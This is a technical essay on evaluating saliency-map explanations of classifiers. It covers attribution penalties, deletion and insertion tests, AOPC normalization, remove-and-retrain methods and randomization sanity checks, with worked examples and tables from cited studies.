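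An image can contain several regions that are each enough for a classifier to recognize the object. Shitole and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch with three such regions, while ordinary saliency maps highlight a narrower area. It is unclear how common this is, because their text and one table report an average of about two non-overlapping regions per image, but another table reports only one for 79% of images. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) also reports that for some images a small patch is enough to classify the object, yet removing that patch doesn't lower the network's confidence.

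A single map also makes it harder to predict what the network will do. In a study with 100 participants, Shitole and colleagues showed people two versions of a photograph with different parts covered and asked which one the network would classify more confidently. People who saw a diagram showing several sufficient regions and the effect of removing patches from each were right significantly more often than people who saw a saliency map.

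### When the map changes more than the behaviour

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026), training on the saliency maps changed the maps more than it changed the networks' behaviour. Each training image comes with a mask of the object, so the methods are not annotation-free. Human annotators normally supply this kind of guidance, but here the masks came from thresholding the images. The images show items of clothing pasted onto CIFAR-10 photographs. Dembinsky and colleagues added a coloured square in the corner, a particular type of background, or a tint over the whole picture as a shortcut that matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. For the main test, they assigned the shortcuts at random, so that a network relying on them would fail.

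Researchers compared methods that act on the saliency map with methods that act on the input. The map methods were attribution penalties, which either penalized gradients outside the object or pulled the map towards the object's mask. The most successful input method trained the network on extra copies of the images that showed only the object.

| Method | Largest average gain in attribution inside the object | Largest average gain in accuracy with random shortcuts |
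|---|---|---|
| Attribution penalties | 14 points | 1.6 points |
| Training on altered inputs | More modest | 4.8 points |

The two columns measure different things, so a gain of 14 points in one need not imply a similar gain in the other. Comparing the rows is more informative, because the method that changed the maps less changed the behaviour more. Dembinsky and colleagues had also chosen the strength of each penalty by accuracy with random shortcuts, which should have favoured the penalties on that measure.

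The penalties acted on the input gradient during training, and their effect was clearest in the maps from gradient-based methods. Gains were weaker and less consistent for methods that cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes. If the networks had fully switched to relying on the object, these methods should have detected this too. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret this pattern as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less informative once people optimize it.

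Changes in faithfulness were mixed. The measure compared how soon the prediction changed when pixels were removed from the top of the ranking and when they were removed from the bottom. For the convolutional network, the attribution penalties improved faithfulness in some settings, mainly for gradient-based maps. With the coloured square at 95%, combining all the methods made the network more accurate and less reliant on the square, and its maps focused more on the object, but faithfulness fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps' focus had shifted to the object more than the network's reliance had. The original maps were faithful in highlighting the square because the original network used it.

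Among annotation-free schemes, Gini and consistency penalties act on the saliency map, while saliency-guided training compares the network's outputs on original and masked inputs. By analogy with the results of Dembinsky and colleagues, masking should be more likely than the penalties to change what the network uses. But they tested none of these schemes, and their altered inputs removed the shortcut. A gradient-based mask would leave the shortcut in place if the network relied on it.

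### A simpler model is easier to explain

Supporters of these schemes can reply that the schemes were never meant to explain the original network. If training produces a network that depends on fewer inputs, its explanation can be both short and complete. An explanation of $f_B$, for example, needs to mention only one sensor. Ilyas and colleagues argue similarly that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful unless the models are trained differently.

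Mehrpanah and colleagues compared this approach with cleaning the map afterwards. They measured how fine-grained a map was by its average spatial frequency, and the "explanation gap" by how far a method moved that average from the plain gradient's. On ImageNette, the plain gradient of a ReLU network had a frequency of 0.390 in their units. SmoothGrad lowered it to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. Training the network with a smoother activation lowered the plain gradient's frequency to 0.202, with no gap. That gap is zero by definition because it is measured from the plain gradient, so it does not show that the gradient predicts the effect of removing pixels. It does mean that the smoother map describes the actual network rather than a smoothed version of it.

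The reply is sound if the model has changed in the way its map suggests. One can test this by varying the low-scoring inputs over their normal range and seeing whether the model's output probabilities change. Even if the reply is sound, it doesn't help someone who has to explain a decision that an earlier network already made, because the new map describes a different model.

Using fewer inputs also does not guarantee that people will understand the model. A network can rely on one small cue that is wrong, like the watermark whose map stays perfectly consistent. The few inputs may also mean nothing to a person. In Carter and colleagues' experiments, people could not recognize the objects from the 5% of pixels that were enough for the networks, and the same was true for an adversarially trained network. A faithful map of a network that used only those pixels would be very sparse but would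 look like scattered dots.

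## Deletion and insertion tests when the model itself has changed

Much of the evidence that a training scheme makes maps more faithful comes from deletion and insertion tests. Researchers designed these tests to compare attribution methods on a single model, where the model's response to missing pixels is the same for every map. A study of a training scheme compares two models, each with its own map, so a score can improve either because the map ranks features better or because the model responds differently to missing features.

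Suppose models A and B both give the right class a probability of 0.9. Blanking the top-ranked fifth of the pixels lowers the probability to 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so B has the better deletion score. Blanking a random fifth lowers it to 0.85 for A and 0.35 for B. Blanking the top-ranked pixels instead of random ones therefore lowers the probability by a further 0.35 for A but only 0.05 for B. B gets the better score because its probability drops sharply whichever pixels are blanked, even though its ranking is much less informative than A's.

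Such shifts occur. On reviews of musical instruments, for example, REGEX training improved even the sufficiency of a random ranking, which contains no information about either model.

### Perfect maps with different scores

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that even a perfect map scores differently on different models. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average drop in the output as the $N$ features disappear one by one in the order $r$:

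$$\mathrm{AOPC}(f, x, r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x) - f(x \setminus r_{1:i})\big].$$

Removing features from the top of the ranking gives comprehensiveness, and removing them from the bottom gives this version of sufficiency.

Take two linear models with four features, all equal to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

Both models output 1, and the weights are the correct attribution for each. Removing the features of $f_1$ one at a time, largest weight first, gives cumulative drops in output of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second model scores better only because it depends mostly on one feature. A training scheme that makes a model rely on fewer inputs can therefore raise comprehensiveness even if the map was perfect both before and after the change.

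Interactions between features also affect the scores. Edin and colleagues consider a model that needs only one feature of each pair, $f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \text{ or } x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$, and a model $f_4$ that needs both, with "and" in place of "or". They tried every order of removal to find the lowest and highest possible scores. The middle column below is the average over all 24 orders, which is the expected score of a random ranking.

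| Model | Lowest AOPC | Random ranking | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$, spread over four features | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.750 |
| $f_2$, mostly one feature | 0.350 | 0.625 | 0.900 |
| $f_3$, either feature of a pair | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.600 |
| $f_4$, both features of a pair | 0.650 | 0.833 | 0.925 |

The worst ranking for $f_4$ has higher comprehensiveness than the best ranking for $f_3$. An image classifier that can recognize an object from any of several regions resembles $f_3$. Training a network to keep its prediction when inputs are missing probably makes it more like $f_3$, and that would lower the comprehensiveness of every map.

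Edin and colleagues propose to rescale each score between the model's own limits:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}.$$

After rescaling, the best ranking has a comprehensiveness of 1 on all four models. Subtracting the random score instead gives it 0.125 on $f_1$ and 0.275 on $f_2$. But if a model collapses no matter what is removed, as model B does, its limits lie close together, and dividing by the small gap between them can turn a negligible difference into a high score. The two corrections address different problems, so it makes sense to report both.

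The limits also vary in real language models. On the same short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues compared rankings before and after rescaling on five text datasets, using both measures. In nine of the ten cases, rescaling changed the order of the models more than the order of the attribution methods. For comprehensiveness on news articles, the rank correlation between raw and rescaled scores was 0.90 for methods but 0.25 for models. They list eleven published studies that compare raw scores across models, including the REGEX paper.

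Finding the exact limits requires trying all $N!$ orders. An approximate search that keeps the $B$ best partial orders needs about $BN^2$ runs of the model. With $B = 5$, this took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens, but the news articles required $B = 1{,}000$. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, even $B = 5$ would require about three million runs per image, compared with about 12,000 if the image were divided into 49 regions.

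### Training with masks and testing with masks

Saliency-guided training includes a half-masked copy of every image, while ordinary training may include none. If this makes the network more confident on damaged images of any kind, the insertion score improves and the deletion score gets worse, even if the saliency map ranks the pixels in the same order.

Published scores sometimes reveal such a shift even without a random ranking. Deleting a random 30% of an image leaves the same kind of picture as restoring a random 70%. If both tests fill the gaps in the same way, a random ranking therefore has the same expected score $R$ on each, and the two leads over random add up to

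$$(\mathrm{Insertion} - R) + (R - \mathrm{Deletion}) = \mathrm{Insertion} - \mathrm{Deletion}.$$

In the brain-scan experiment, this difference was $0.73 - 0.36 = 0.37$ for the ordinary network and $0.78 - 0.41 = 0.37$ with the consistency penalty. This suggests that the penalty made the network more confident on damaged scans rather than improving its map. The evidence is not conclusive, because insertion tests often start from a blurred image, while deletion tests blank the pixels.

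The MNIST result for saliency-guided training doesn't fit this explanation. General robustness to missing pixels should have made the deletion score worse, but the score improved considerably. The network learned specifically to keep its prediction without its low-gradient pixels, and it may have come to depend more heavily on the rest. If so, the improvement could resemble the step from $f_1$ to $f_2$, where the model changes but the map becomes no more accurate.

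Some scores also measure what the loss already trained the model to do. The saliency-guided loss compares the prediction on the full input with the prediction after masking the lowest-ranked features, and sufficiency makes nearly the same comparison. On Movie Reviews, Ismail and colleagues masked 60% of the words in training, and the sufficiency of the gradient ranking then improved from 0.042 to 0.013. The gain in comprehensiveness on the same dataset is better evidence, because the loss never removes the top-ranked words. The overlap between loss and scores is greater for Jiao and colleagues, whose loss includes the heights of both the insertion and deletion curves.

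### Masking as a precondition for the test

One can also argue that the fault lies with the ordinary model, whose prediction may change just because the masked input is unlike its training data. Given this known problem, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) conclude in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* that a deletion test is meaningful only if the model was trained on masked inputs.

Their method changes only the fine-tuning of RoBERTa, a language model pretrained to fill in masked words. Half the examples in each batch stay intact. For each of the others, the training code picks a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and masks that share of the words at random. Across 16 classification datasets, this did not reduce performance on intact text, but training took up to about twice as many passes through the data.

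Two checks support the claim that ordinary models cannot handle masks. With every word masked, only the length of the text remains, so a model that can handle masks should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, while models with masked fine-tuning roughly matched it. Madsen and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity on masked test inputs with their activity on validation data. They masked these inputs according to each attribution method, because masking the most important words is not the same as masking random ones. Only masked fine-tuning consistently kept the activity within the range seen on validation data.

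They then measured faithfulness by masking the top 10% of words, recomputing the attribution on what was left, masking the next 10%, and so on. The score is the area between the curve of model performance under this masking and the curve for random masking on the same model. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the gradient scored 12.2%. Masking one word at a time and recording the effect scored 51.6%. The signed product of input and gradient scored −3.7%, worse than random.

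Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extend the argument from fine-tuning to the original training of a model. The paper appeared in August 2026, and its authors include Aya Abdelsalam Ismail, the first author of the saliency-guided training paper. It divides faithfulness into two conditions:

- **Agreement** requires the attribution to predict how the output changes under a given set of interventions, within a stated tolerance.
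- **Validity** requires those interventions to be ones that the model's training covered.

On this account, gradients on an ordinary model tend to fail on agreement, because they describe only tiny changes. Removing features from an ordinary model fails on validity. The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, learns to reconstruct text in which a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, has given way to a mask symbol. The symbol thus acquires a learned meaning, "no information here", which the paper calls a trained absence baseline. The score of token $i$ is the drop in the output when the symbol takes its place:

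$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $\ell_y$ is the model's score for the output token $y$. For one token, agreement is automatic, because the attribution is the measured effect. For several tokens together it is not. In a model like $f_3$, removing either feature of a pair changes nothing, so both score zero, yet removing both lowers the output.

I find this argument convincing for tests on one model, but it does not justify comparing a model that trained on masks with one that did not. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar acknowledge this. They claim that masked fine-tuning makes attributions more faithful, but they did not measure faithfulness after ordinary fine-tuning because they consider the measurement invalid there. Instead, they compared their results with an earlier experiment that retrained the model after each removal. On SST2, the gradient's score relative to an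 ideal ranking was 40.4% with masked fine-tuning and 26.1% in the earlier experiment. They call this comparison imperfect, since both the model and the test had changed.

Saliency-guided training doesn't meet the precondition either. It always masks the features with the lowest gradients, whereas a deletion test removes the highest-scoring features first and continues until none are left. Training on random masks at every rate prepares a network both for losing its highest-scoring features and for losing all of them. The two positions are therefore compatible. If a valid test requires training with masks, both models in the comparison should train on random ones.

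### What replaces a missing feature

Ismail and colleagues knew of the problem and ran their deletion test for images only on MNIST, where the background is normally black and a blackened pixel therefore resembles the training data. To show why this matters, they removed the top-ranked pixels from the inputs to an ordinarily trained MNIST network in three ways: painting them black, filling them with the average pixel value, and filling them with the average and retraining the network. Neither of the last two accuracy curves resembled the one for black pixels. They concluded that deletion tests may be unreliable unless one knows what an uninformative feature looks like.

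The experiment clearly shows that the replacement value matters, but it is less clear that black is the correct reference. Black pixels are common in digit images, but they can still carry information, since blackening the middle of an 8 can make it look like a 0. The experiment also compared replacement values only on the ordinary network, so it doesn't show whether saliency-guided training would keep its lead with a different value.

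*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tests four ways to delete image patches, using one vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or no lesion. The first two fill the patch with "black" or "white", each ten standard deviations from the average intensity and outside the range of the test scans. The third fills it with that scan's lowest intensity. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the pixels unchanged and blocks the transformer from attending to the patch. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention of all layers with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients over positions.

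| Map | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every map scores about the same as a random one, near the 0.33 of a three-way guess. The network apparently fails once any black patches appear. With attention masking, the best maps beat the random ranking by 0.176. HiResCAM gets a lower, and therefore better, raw score with black patches (0.358) than with attention masking (0.417), but it beats the random ranking only with attention masking. This is the same situation as with model B, except that here the replacement changed instead of the model. A training scheme that makes a network more or less sensitive to black patches could have the same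 effect.

Poolpol and colleagues also warn against mixing maps that explain a particular class with maps that do not. When they averaged Grad-CAM over the three classes, its deletion score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random ranking. The results come from one model with 57% accuracy, and the paper gives two different scores for one method under the same masking, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

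### Retraining and its side effects

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) trains a new network on the altered images, so that they resemble the data it learned from. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* reports a demonstration with 16 features, four of them informative. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left. Without retraining, it did not hold steady up to that point.

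The drawback is that a new network can switch to features that the original did not use. In the earlier example of two sensors with identical readings, a faithful map of the model $2x_1$ gives the first sensor the full score. If one removes that sensor and retrains, the new model uses the second sensor and loses no accuracy, so the test gives a faithful map a poor score. Images contain a lot of this redundancy. On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that when integrated gradients or guided backpropagation chose the pixels to remove, accuracy did not drop until 70% were gone. Recomputing the attribution after each removal, as Madsen and colleagues do, reduces the problem because the copy of a removed feature then moves up the ranking.

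Retraining can also leak the class through the shape of the blanked area, like the shoe outline in the discussion of DiffROAR. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85% for full images. They write the information $I$ that the altered image $x'$ contains about the class $C$ as

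$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x'),$$

where $M$ is the mask. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask, and the third offsets it to the extent that the altered image hides the mask. With a fixed fill colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is close to zero and the leak goes uncorrected.

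Saliency-guided training may have the same leak. Its masks depend on the network's own gradient, so the pattern of random pixels could reveal the class to the network. I know of no test of this.

Remove and Debias (ROAD), proposed by Rong and colleagues, hides the mask by estimating each missing pixel from its neighbours, weighting the four direct ones by 1/6 each and the diagonal ones by 1/12. Where adjacent pixels are missing, it solves their equations together, then adds a little noise. With a fixed fill colour, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods (correlation −0.01). ROAD's fill raised the correlation to 0.61. Retraining then hardly affected the rankings, so ROAD skips it, which cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

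These gains are for ranking attribution methods on one network. ROAD makes the altered images less strange, but two differently trained networks can still react differently to the smooth patches it leaves. ROAD also relies on neighbouring pixels resembling each other, so it works only for images, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes.

Smooth maps have an advantage in both tests. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) blurred finished maps without using the network. Such blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAD score in most comparisons. A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels can be used to restore an isolated missing pixel but not the middle of a large hole. A training scheme that produces smoother or more compact maps could benefit in the same way. Applying the same blur to both models' maps before ranking the pixels would reduce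 this advantage.

### A fair comparison

Let $G(m)$ be the lead of model $m$'s map over a random ranking on that same model:

$$G(m) = \mathrm{Deletion}_{\text{random}}(m) - \mathrm{Deletion}_{\text{map}}(m).$$

In the opening example, which tested only one level of removal, the lead is 0.35 for A and 0.05 for B. Using this lead instead of the raw score is the first of four requirements for a fair comparison, and it takes only some extra runs of each model.

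The next is a control network that trains on random masks. It should have the same masked share, replacement values and penalty weight as the guided network, and the same computing time. The improvement over ordinary training then splits into two parts:

$$G(\text{guided}) - G(\text{ordinary}) = \big[G(\text{guided}) - G(\text{control})\big] + \big[G(\text{control}) - G(\text{ordinary})\big].$$

If the leads were 0.35 for the guided network, 0.32 for the control and 0.20 for the ordinary one, masking in general would account for 0.12 of the improvement, and choosing the masks by gradient would account for only 0.03. Random masking is already a common technique. Ismail and colleagues cite a method that hides random squares of training images to make networks more robust.

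The test should also use a replacement value that was not used as a mask in training any of the networks, because a network may otherwise do well by having learned to recognize the mask. Madsen and colleagues could object that an unfamiliar replacement makes the test invalid, so the guided network and the control should also be tested with the replacement used in their training. If the guided network outperforms the control in both tests, neither familiarity nor unfamiliarity with the mask is likely to explain the lead.

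Finally, the map should come from an attribution method that the training did not use. Integrated gradients is only a partial check on a training scheme that ranks features by gradient, because it averages the same gradients. Covering parts of the image and recording how the output changes is more independent of the training, though it closely resembles the deletion test.

The table shows how far the three groups of experiments by Ismail and colleagues meet these requirements.

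| Experiment | Random ranking on each model | Random-mask control | New replacement value | Other attribution methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | In the plots, not in the reported areas | No | Yes, black instead of random values | Yes, all gradient-based |
| Text | One random score for both models | No | Yes, removal instead of a repeated word | Yes, all gradient-based |
| Time series | Yes | No | Partly, both draw on normal readings | Yes, all gradient-based |

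Other studies include different controls. The REGEX paper reports a random ranking for each model and tests DeepLift, which it did not use in training. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar trained on random masks and compared every map with a random ranking on the same model, but did not include a gradient-guided scheme for comparison. Jiao and colleagues included no random ranking or random-mask control, and took their insertion and deletion scores from the attribution method they trained. DiffROAR avoids the difference in how two models react to missing pixels, but only by scoring newly trained networks instead of the models themselves.

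The missing control is a network trained on random masks. Training it would take as long as saliency-guided training on CIFAR-10, which took about two and a half hours on one graphics card.

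## Randomization tests on regularized models

Deletion tests measure whether the top features in a saliency map drive the model's output, while randomization tests address the more basic question of whether the map depends at all on what the model learned. For a network trained with an attribution penalty, the result of a randomization test depends on which part of the learning the test randomizes.

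### The two tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, and on smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In the main version, they started with the layer nearest the output and randomized one more layer or block at each step until no learned weights remained. They compared the new maps with the originals each time. Inception v3 took 17 steps.

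For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a second network on shuffled labels until it reproduced over 95% of them. A network can only do this by memorizing, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same saliency map for a CT scan as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

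| Attribution | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still highlights most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline of the object remains |

Integrated gradients gives a mixed result because it multiplies an averaged gradient by the input. On MNIST, a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so the digit stays visible.

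A map can pass the test without being right. For example, if a map passes under rank correlation, it also passes with its ranking reversed, so that the least relevant pixel comes first. Reversing the maps of both networks doesn't change the correlation between them, so the score stays the same.

### Random weights also erase the penalty

Because a penalty affects the maps through the weights, randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned from both the penalty and the labels, and the test cannot separate the two. Suppose a penalty caused a network to have large gradients along outlines, whatever the image's class. Randomizing the weights would remove the outlines from the map, and because the map changed, it would pass the test, even though it was no more informative about the class than the output of an edge detector.

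The result also depends heavily on the formula for the map. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies the product of gradient and input without changing the trained network, and the modified map changes much more when the weights are randomized. The input gradient and Grad-CAM already pass on ordinary networks, so a pass on a regularized network mostly repeats a known result.

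Pillai and colleagues chose Grad-CAM for CGC partly because it passes randomization tests. That is a sensible reason to prefer it to guided backpropagation, but those tests were run on ordinary networks, and the main text of their paper reports none on the networks they trained. Jiao and colleagues, who align the order of a search across flips, randomized the weights of their ViT-B layer by layer. The heatmaps they show change visibly, but they don't report a similarity score. The heatmaps also come from Grad-ECLIP rather than the search that their loss trains, so they tell us little about the loss.

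### The same penalty on shuffled labels

A more informative test would keep the penalty and shuffle the labels. It needs four networks, two trained with the penalty and two without. In each pair, one network trains on true labels and the other on shuffled labels. Suppose their saliency maps had these average Gini indices.

| Training | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 0.50 | 0.48 |
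| With penalty | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The penalty increases sparsity by 0.20 with true labels and by 0.19 with shuffled ones. It would increase sparsity almost as much when the images contain nothing that predicts the label, so the gain would not be evidence that the network had found the relevant features. If the gain with shuffled labels were only 0.05, most of the gain with true labels would depend on the real relationship between images and classes.

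This test is worth running on annotation-free schemes. The Gini penalty, the consistency term in CGC and the KL term in saliency-guided training don't use the labels directly, so they push towards clean maps whether or not the labels make sense. GC does use labels to choose its distractors, so after the labels are shuffled, a distractor might show the same kind of object as the original image.

If a network trained on shuffled labels produced clean maps, that would not prove the maps are unfaithful. The network may memorize its training images from a few pixels, and a sparse map would then describe it correctly. Checking this would require a deletion test on each network.

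A penalty may also make shuffled labels harder to memorize. If the ordinary network fits 99% of them and the penalized network only 60%, their maps may differ because the penalized network learned less. Comparing the networks at equal training accuracy would help, but *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) offers a neater solution by training networks on different tasks with the same images.

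Their purpose was to criticize the weight test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network's map may highlight the digit, which is also the correct answer. Similar maps would then reflect the task and not a defect in the attribution method. They therefore define the effect of training on the map of an image $x$ across several tasks $t$:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big[\Phi(M_t, x) - \Phi(M', x)\big]\Pr(t \mid x),$$

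where $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random one. If the only task is the usual one, this reduces to the original comparison.

In one experiment, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST digits. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify what was added, both to 99% accuracy. In a second experiment, they paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. Judging by example maps, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object on these tasks and its maps looked clearly different from the random network's, so it passed the randomization test.

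To test a penalty with the same design, one could train a digit network and a shape network with that penalty and measure how much of each map lies on the object the network classifies. If the maps shift from the digit to the shape when the task changes, the clean map depends on what the network learned to classify. If both networks produce the same clean map, it comes from the penalty and the image. This test avoids the problem with shuffled labels because neither network has to memorize anything, but it only works for images made for the purpose.

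### Training gradients to match guided backpropagation

*A Learning Paradigm for Interpretable Gradients* (Torres Figueroa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains networks so that their input gradient resembles a guided backpropagation map. This is a hard case because guided backpropagation is the attribution method best known for failing randomization tests.

Consider a ReLU unit with input $u$, and let $\delta$ be the derivative that arrives from the layer above. Ordinary backpropagation passes $\delta$ down if $u$ is positive. Guided backpropagation also requires $\delta$ to be positive:

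$$\delta_{\text{ordinary}} = \mathbf{1}[u>0]\,\delta, \qquad \delta_{\text{guided}} = \mathbf{1}[u>0]\,\max(0,\delta).$$

The training loss for $n$ images is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\!\Big(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_C}{\partial x_i},\ \frac{\partial^G \mathcal{L}_C}{\partial x_i}\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the classification loss and $\partial^G$ marks the guided version. Training treats the guided map as a fixed target and adjusts only the ordinary gradient towards it. Each step takes five passes through the network instead of two.

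A small example shows what this can do to a model. For simplicity, it uses the class score instead of the loss. Let

$$f(x) = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2) - c\,\max(0,\ x_2),$$

with $c = 1$ and the input $(1, 1)$. The two $x_2$ terms cancel, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$, and setting $x_2$ to zero leaves the output at 1. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signal from the second unit and gives $(1, 1)$, which wrongly credits $x_2$. The penalty can bring the gradient closer to this target by lowering $c$. At $c = 0$ both maps are $(1, 1)$, and both are now correct, because the model has started to use $x_2$. The task loss will resist this change if $x_2$ is only noise.

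The trained map is still an ordinary gradient, so it would very probably pass the weight randomization test. Randomizing the weights would bring back the negative signals and make the gradient look noisy again. A scheme could therefore train the gradient to match an attribution that fails this test and still pass it. The shuffled-label test would be harder for this scheme to pass, because guided backpropagation still highlights most of the digit in a network trained on shuffled labels. The gradient would be trained toward a similar target with true or shuffled labels and might look clean with both. Torres Figueroa and colleagues report neither test.

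They trained two networks on CIFAR-100 and evaluated five attribution methods from the Grad-CAM family. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM itself. Average drop is the average percentage by which the class probability falls when an image is multiplied by its map, which darkens low-scoring areas.

| Measure | ResNet-18, ordinary → trained | MobileNet-V2, ordinary → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 73.42 → 72.86 | 59.43 → 62.36 |
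| Average drop (lower is better) | 30.16 → 28.09 | 44.64 → 40.89 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 58.47 → 58.76 | 44.64 → 45.57 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 17.47 → 17.57 | 14.34 → 15.20 |

Insertion scores improved in all ten comparisons across the two networks and five methods, and deletion scores got worse in nine. We would expect this if the networks had become more confident on damaged images in general. For ResNet-18, the difference between insertion and deletion scores rose only from 41.00 to 41.19. This difference is only a rough guide, because the insertion test started from a blurred image and the deletion test painted pixels black.

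The improvement in average drop is larger, but it also varies with small changes in the penalty. At $\lambda = 0.005$ the ResNet-18 score was 30.10, almost the same as without the penalty, and at 0.0075, the value they chose, it was 28.09. Much of that gap may come from variation between training runs. At every larger value they tried, up to 10, the score was about 1 to 2 points better than the ordinary network's, so some of the gain is probably real.

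None of these scores measures the input gradient, the map that the penalty trains. The evidence for that map consists of example pictures in which Torres Figueroa and colleagues see slightly less noise.

Guided backpropagation may also be a better target than its reputation suggests. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of ImageNet photographs with blurred copies and measured how fast the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the gradient and integrated gradients, although both do better on the weight randomization test. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019), which compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks, could not confirm that guided backpropagation ignores the weights.

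### Noise lowers the similarity score

Binder and colleagues trace part of this disagreement to the similarity measure. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps $A$ and $B$ patch by patch. For each patch, it takes a term that compares the two means, which is 1 if they are equal, and multiplies it by

$$\frac{k + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{k + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)},$$

where $k$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the score is close to zero. Pure noise therefore gets one of the best possible results. A noisy attribution can beat an informative one in the same way.

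This disadvantages cleaner maps. If training removes noise from the gradient, the maps before and after randomization may become more similar, which gives the network a worse score than an ordinary one. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, saw this effect without retraining, when they removed noise by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it. The similarity of gradient-based maps rose strongly, while that of guided backpropagation maps barely changed. The largest gap between attribution methods shrank from 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18.

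Top-down randomization also leaves much of the network intact at first. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, that pixel stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do, and a faithful map should still show this. Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated. They also prove that large activations are likely to dominate a unit's output under random weights. By their formula, if two groups have the same number of inputs and one is at least ten times as active as the other, the less active group has about a 3% chance of contributing more.

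This matters for CGC, which shapes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. If those maps contain compact blobs, randomizing only the classifier above them changes how Grad-CAM weights the blobs but not where they are. The saliency map could stay compact until the test randomizes the layers below. Randomizing from the bottom up, or all layers at once, avoids this. Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization has an effect, not to rank methods that pass.

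### Similarity between sparse maps

Sparse maps cause problems of their own, especially in the proposed shuffled-label test, where both maps may be sparse. Suppose two MNIST maps agree exactly on the 50 most important pixels, while the other 734 have tiny scores in random order. Their expected rank correlation is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{734}{784}\right)^3 \approx 0.18,$$

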